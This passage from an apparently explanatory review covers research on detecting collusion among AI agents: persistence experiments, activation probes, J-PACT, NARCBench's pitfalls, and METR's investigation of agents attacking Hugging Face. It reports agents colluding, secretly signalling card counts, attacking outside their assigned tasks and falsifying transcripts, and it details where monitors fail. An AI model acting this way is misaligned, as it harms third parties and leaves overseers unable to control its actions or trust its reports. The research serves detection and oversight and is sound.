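| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops, and both agents lose their past chat | 0% | 100% | 45% |
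| The reward stops, and both agents lose all memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A fresh agent replaces one partner, without the reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A fresh agent replaces one partner, with the reward | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Fresh agents replace both partners, with the reward | 12% | 79% | 16% |

In 150 episodes per model, fresh pairs that never received a reward never both accepted. Sharing a model is therefore not enough to produce this behaviour. The pairs needed the reward to start, but afterwards their memory could sustain the behaviour without it. GPT-6-Luna pairs relied on the chat to sustain it, while DeepSeek pairs continued almost unchanged after losing any single part of their memory.

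While the reward was still in place, two GPT-6-Luna agents were colluding within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs if one of them was an experienced colluder, but in only 2 of 15 runs if both were fresh. The mixed pairs colluded sooner mostly because only one agent still had to change. Newcomers accepted 40% of the time beside a colluder and 31% beside another fresh agent, a difference that chance could easily explain, so these rates are not clear evidence that colluders recruited them. Gemini's newcomers did respond to their partner, accepting 49% of the time beside a colluder and 22% otherwise. DeepSeek's fresh pairs started colluding so quickly that the experiment couldn't measure any effect of an experienced partner.

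Cahyono also repaired the underlying problem by letting the agents send complete work logs, then planted faulty work. The former colluders accepted it in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases for the three models, so they had not learned to accept everything. His figures for persistence may be too high for agents in general, because he included only pairs that had started colluding within ten rewarded episodes. His main experiments also used only one kind of task.

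### Reading the agents' activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether an agent is colluding. Rose and colleagues train a probe on individual agents and then combine its scores for each agent into one score for the group.

Combining the agents' scores raises the earlier problem of choosing among many possible groups. Suppose scores are normally distributed with variance 1, and the mean is 0 for honest agents and 1 for colluders. A colluder is then e^(x − ½) times as likely as an honest agent to score x. If A, B, C and D score 0.1, −0.4, 1.8 and 1.5, the best explanation is that C and D are colluding, which makes the scores e^(1.3 + 1.0), or about 10, times as likely as they would be with no collusion. Averaging this ratio over all 11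 groups of two or more agents gives only 2.9.

Rose and colleagues test both approaches, along with simpler rules such as taking the highest score. They know of no rule that is always the most powerful, and none was best across all their tasks and models.

The NARCBench benchmark has three parts. Core contains 50 committee discussions from 17 fields. Transfer contains other tasks, such as sabotaging a code review. Stego is a blackjack game in which one player secretly signals the card count to another. In the collusion runs, some agents receive private instructions to work together against the group's task.

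*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) proposes J-PACT, a method that doesn't require the labelled examples of collusion that probes need for training. It translates activations into the words a model is disposed to output, then looks for words that one pair of agents shares more strongly than other pairs do.

Let z_i be the share of agent i's activations that the method assigns to a word. The strength of a pair's shared concept is

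g_ij = √(z_i × z_j)

If the shares for "conceal" are 0.09 for C, 0.04 for D, and 0.01 each for A and B, then g is 0.06 for the pair C and D, and averages 0.025 over the four pairs that combine one of them with A or B. The difference, 0.035, counts towards the suspicion score of C and D. If all four agents had the same share for "budget" because they were discussing a budget, the difference would be zero. J-PACT averages the positive differences over words, layers and rounds, and reports the pair with the highest score.

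Molinari and Bettineschi compared the two methods on four open models. The table shows their average AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusion run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random scoring would give 0.5. They trained the probes only on Core and tested them on fields left out of training.

| Part of NARCBench | Probes | J-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.993 | 0.921 |
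| Transfer | 0.729 | 0.519 |
| Stego | 0.999 | 0.991 |

The near-perfect scores on Stego are impressive because the collusion was hard to detect from the messages. Even with examples of collusion from Core, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 collusion runs by reading the transcripts. But the drop on Transfer is large, and Rose and colleagues also found only partial transfer to settings in which collusion emerged without instructions. Probes matter most in such settings. In one, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

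J-PACT did no better than chance on Transfer because its agents had different roles. Two honest code reviewers share concepts that the developer doesn't, so they can look like a suspicious pair. Transfer also provided only one round per agent, and on Core, using one round instead of three reduced J-PACT's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.78.

With only four agents, J-PACT also can't distinguish the colluding pair from the other two agents, because it compares each pair with the other. When it flagged a Core run, its top pair was one of these two pairs in 99% of cases, compared with 33% for a random choice.

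In the blackjack game, Molinari and Bettineschi also changed the activations of the player receiving the signal. When they swapped the directions for "hot" and "negative" in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the player read 57% of negative counts as hot, compared with 2% before. Swapping the directions of random words had no such effect. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the player uses these internal concepts to decode the signal.

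### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

A probe may score a high AUROC on NARCBench without detecting collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* uses 2,500 simulated committee discussions among copies of Qwen3-14B to identify three pitfalls.

When the discussion is scored after the vote, a rule that flags every committee in which someone voted for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 without using any activations. The same rule detects nothing before the vote. NARCBench also scores its committees after the vote.

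A deeper problem is that every colluder in NARCBench received an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could do well just by detecting the instruction. The paper therefore adds agents that receive the same instruction and refuse to follow it. It also tests AcMAS, a published detector that flags unusual activations, and two new probes. One was trained on examples that included refusals, and the other on agents that had the same prompt and chose for themselves whether to collude.

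| Detector | AUROC, colluders against refusers | After removing the instruction and private messages |
|---|---|---|
| NARCBench method | 0.46 | – |
| AcMAS | 0.57 | – |
| Probe trained with refusers | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on free choices | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The NARCBench method could not separate colluders from refusers at all. AcMAS flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. The probe trained with refusers seemed to separate the two groups perfectly, but the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence saying that they had declined. When the same model processed the same public messages without the instruction or the private messages, most of the separation disappeared. Part of that drop may have occurred because the probe had not been trained on such inputs.

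Comparisons with text monitors can also make a probe look better than it is. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote. Even a monitor given every agent's public position in each round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A probe that beats such a monitor may just be detecting an instruction that the monitor wasn't given.

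The benchmark has several other honest groups that a crude detector would wrongly flag. Some agents use a private channel for an honest purpose, some openly prefer the option colluders would push, and some committees face open pressure to cut costs. The NARCBench method barely separated colluders from the agents with honest private channels (0.60). With all these groups included, it caught about 6% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

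The activations still seem to contain some information about the agents' decisions. The probe trained on free choices kept an AUROC of 0.73 without the instruction, and it caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. If 50 of 1,000 committees were colluding, it would flag about 22 of them and about 10 honest ones. But changing the wording of the prompts changes the false-alarm rate, so a deployed monitor could do worse.

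In another test, the researchers trained the collusive goal into the agents' weights and gave them no instruction. The probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995. An instruction can't explain this result, but the probes may have detected some other trace of the training.

J-PACT has not been tested in the same way. Molinari and Bettineschi compared colluders with agents that had honest instructions, so a pair in which both agents read a collusive instruction and refused it might also get a high score.

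### Access and shared models

All these methods require more than a joint action log, and a shared model can mislead each of them in a different way.

| Method | Access | How a shared model could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition games | Control over payoffs or minimum prices, and a record of who departs from the proposal | Copies that help strangers out of habit look like partners |
| Partner–outsider test | Logged prompts and the ability to replay them | The outsider also knows any code stored in the weights, so the gap shrinks |
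| Persistence experiments | Saved histories, and control over rewards and memory | Fresh copies may develop the behaviour by themselves while the reward continues |
| Activation probes | Every agent's activations and labelled examples | Copies that read the same text about deception may all get high scores |
| J-PACT | Activations of agents that all run on one model | Copies with similar roles share concepts that the others lack |

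An investigator can check for most of these errors by testing copies of the model that have never interacted. If C accepts a loss to help a fresh copy of D's model as readily as it does to help D, its help for D is not evidence of a partnership. This check fails for a code stored in the weights, because every copy has it. Denamganaï suggests also testing C with an outsider that runs on a different model. If C favors D over the outsider by more than it favors D over the fresh copy, the shared weights probably carry the code.

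### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning.

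A log of actions alone would have been ambiguous. The agents ran on only a few models, and a mistake in the test gave many of them impossible tasks. Copies of one model that faced the same obstacle might have chosen the same target without any contact. The messages ruled this out as the main explanation. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

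The messages also showed who directed whom. During its active periods, one agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that METR could trace to that agent. A dependence graph might have linked these agents, but it would not have shown what they asked one another to do.

METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but believed it would help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. This resembles the sacrifice that the coalition games test for, although recruiters often picked agents with little of their budget left, which made the sacrifice smaller.

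The record still lacked a small fraction of the agents' communication, and agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. METR found only small-scale falsification but could not rule out larger cases that were harder to detect. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the runs.

The evidence clearly meets the first two conditions in Rose and colleagues' definition of collusion, but it is less clear whether the attack would have happened without the communication. METR thinks agents working alone would probably not have achieved some of what the group did, but adds that this is hard to know without further experiments. The investigators could not run the main model involved, an internal OpenAI system, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.
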